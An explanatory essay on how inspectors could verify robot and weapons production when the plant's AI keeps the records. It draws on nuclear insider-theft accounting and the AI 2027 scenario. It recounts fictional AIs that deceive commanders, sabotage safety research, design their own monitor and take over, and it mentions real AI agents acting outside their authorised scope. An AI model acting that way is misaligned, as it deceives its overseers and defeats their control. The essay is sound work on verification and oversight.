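Inspectors would learn very little from comparing a plant's accounting records with its operating records if the same AI wrote both. Daily stock reports would help inspectors keep up with fast growth, but they have the same weakness if the plant's AI compiles them.

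Other evidence depends less on the AI, provided that people outside the plant control how they collect it:

| Evidence | How far it depends on the plant's AI | What it would still show |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and notifications | Almost entirely | What the AI reported, for comparison with other evidence |
| Company records | Heavily, unless suppliers and customers keep their own | Contradictions between companies |
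| Interviews with staff | Partly, since staff may know only what the AI told them | What people saw and did themselves |
| Inspectors' cameras and gate counters | Little, if their data bypass the plant's computers | What passed a particular place |
| Seals | Little, if people fit and check them | Whether someone has opened a container since the last check |
| Independent measurements and human counts | Little | What is in the places that people examined |
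| Overhead images | Hardly at all | New buildings, extensions and outdoor equipment |

Losing reliable declarations would still weaken the methods at the bottom of the table. People can count the robots in a warehouse without AI help, but they need to know which warehouses to enter. If the AI leaves a warehouse off the declaration, even the host government can't tell them where to look.

Records from other companies could help inspectors check a factory's own. If a gear maker reports delivering 600,000 reducers to a robot plant that records receiving 570,000, inspectors can spot the discrepancy without fully trusting either company. This works only while the two companies keep their books separately. If both use the same AI system for purchasing and accounts, their figures may match even when they are wrong, because one system produced both.

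An honest operator can also learn something new from independent measurements. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, gives the example of THORP, a British reprocessing plant. Long-term monitoring of the differences between what shippers reported and what the plant measured revealed that plutonium solution was leaking from the vessel that dissolved the fuel.

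### Accounting against insiders

Nuclear plants already have rules for catching a thief who works there. The IAEA's 2015 guide, *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, warns that the thief could be a manager, or even one of the people who keep the accounts. The measures it recommends are therefore meant to work without relying on anyone's honesty.

The guide recommends that the head of accounting be independent of the departments that handle nuclear material and able to go directly to the plant's general manager. It also recommends separating duties, so that one person might calibrate a scale and weigh a container while another independently enters the result. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people watch each other or the material, and both must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong procedure.

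The guide calls for stocktaking by people who are not responsible for the material, and says nobody should count alone. It recommends a log of every change to the data that nobody can alter, and safeguards against malicious acts by the computer system's administrator. Sending parts of one sample to several laboratories makes the analysis harder to manipulate.

Much of arms-control verification would suit a robot factory. The AI could plan production while people who don't answer to it count the parts, using scales and scanners it can't adjust. Suppose the records show 20,000 reducers in 200 crates, but 20 crates are short. If the counters open 30 crates at random, they have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one short crate. They would have to draw the crate numbers themselves, because a sample the AI chose would prove very little.

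The comparison starts to fail when the AI is everywhere in the organisation, because Kikuchi's insider still has colleagues who are probably honest. Kikuchi quotes an early American government view that any theft within a national nuclear programme was "most likely to be on a small scale" and the work of one or a few people. The government presumed that managers and staff would generally follow national policy. Even so, Kikuchi considers the two-person rule inadequate, since terrorists could coerce an employee by taking their family hostage, and he wants more frequent measurements of the material.

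Separating duties works because several people are unlikely to be dishonest at once. If each of three people has a 1 in 100 chance of being dishonest, and their chances are independent, the chance that all three are dishonest is 1 in a million. If copies of one AI model do all three jobs, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of having a hidden aim that every copy would share, the chance that all three are dishonest is still 1 in 100, and adding more copies does not reduce it. Models from different developers would probably be safer, but their faults may not be independent, because developers train models in similar ways.

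The two-person rule has another problem in a factory that an AI designed. Two people may see all of a new production line and still not understand it well enough to notice that something is wrong. For example, they could count crates reliably but might not know whether an unfamiliar machine was doing its declared job.

The most useful separation is therefore between the AI and people or simple instruments, rather than between one AI and another. This would slow the plant, since somebody has to stop and count. The IAEA also warns that stocktaking alone may not detect theft in time, so a plant would still need seals and monitors between counts.

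### When the government ordered the weapons

None of these checks would reveal a problem if the government itself had asked for the robots, as it does in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. They aimed to describe a plausible future rather than recommend one, and they say that events after 2026 are much harder to predict. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

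In the race ending, a fictional American company develops a misaligned AI called Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to the government and the armed forces. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones in which AI plans the factories and directs the human workers. Most of the output goes into building more factories, and the rest goes to consumers and the military. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month.

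The buildup would be easy to see by satellite, and nobody is trying to hide it. The governments ordered it and investors are paying for it. The scenario has no treaty limit on robots at this point. Even if both countries had agreed to a limit of 20 million each, production at that rate would take more than a year and a half to reach it. Until then, inspectors would correctly report that both sides were complying.

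Counting weapons does not show who controls them. A robot that obeys its army and one that would obey a misaligned AI have identical entries in a register and look the same at a factory gate.

The treaty in the scenario has a similar flaw, because monitors check which AI the chips are running but could not learn from this what that AI will do. In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms buildup and replace both their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The AIs propose the deal and help design the successor. International monitors watch the United States replace its AI, Agent-5, on all its chips. The replacement is real, but Consensus-1 serves the aims of the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

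*AI 2027* also explains how such a treaty might succeed. If people knew how to make a very capable AI follow a treaty, each country could gradually install one on its own computers. Once the AI ran on most of a country's computers, it would help expose any data centres the government had kept back. But this works only if governments can already control the AI, and monitors can't establish that by watching the installation.

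The scenario is a useful test for a proposed agreement because it separates the risk that a government cheats from the risk that it gets exactly what it ordered. A single scenario is not evidence that events would go this way.

Verification could help earlier in the race. Inspectors who had visited Chinese factories could give American commanders evidence about China's weapons that had not come from Agent-5. If the AI had exaggerated the threat, the commanders might notice. A low limit on armed robots would also shrink the force that an AI might later control. But each government would have to accept the limit while its rival was arming and its most trusted adviser was arguing against it. In the scenario, China offers major concessions for a pause in late 2027, and the American president refuses because his side is winning.

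Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, have since called for an international deal to avoid such a race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. That would give governments time to investigate who or what controlled their weapons before those weapons numbered in the millions.

An agreement could require every armed robot to have a mechanical switch that cuts off its battery. Inspectors could test the switches on a random sample of robots without trusting any software. They would learn whether a person standing beside a robot could stop it, but not whose orders the robot would follow after it left the depot.

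### Could inspectors trust their own AI?

Inspectors would probably need AI to search satellite images and records from thousands of factories. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that AI would be the subject of an agreement as well as a tool for monitoring or evading it. Inspectors would have a particular problem if they bought their software from the company whose AI ran the factories.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company uses older AI models to monitor newer ones, which partly works at first. The older model, Agent-3, notices that its successor does better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to the successor, which suggests that it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception. But the tests also produce false alarms, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the successor. Later, Agent-5 designs much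 of the system that is supposed to monitor it. An inspectorate could face the same difficulty in choosing an AI monitor, because a weaker AI may miss what a stronger one is doing, while a stronger monitor is harder for people to check.

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope during tests, so inspectors could not assume that their own AI tools would do only their assigned job.

People can check the sites an AI tool flags much more easily than the sites it clears. If the tool reports an undeclared building, an analyst can look at the image and an inspector can visit. If it clears 6,400 factories, hardly anyone will look at them again. If it wrongly cleared five of those factories and people re-examine 300 chosen at random, they have only about a 21 per cent chance of picking any of the five. Random re-examination would expose a tool that often makes mistakes, but probably not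 one that fails in a few important cases.

Inspectors could improve their chances by testing the AI tool on sites where they already know the answer and comparing its results with those of another developer's software. They wouldn't need AI for some jobs, since a simple counter can record crates passing a gate. They could also let the AI suggest extra sites to visit but not remove any from the list, and reserve a share of their visits for sites that people draw by lot.
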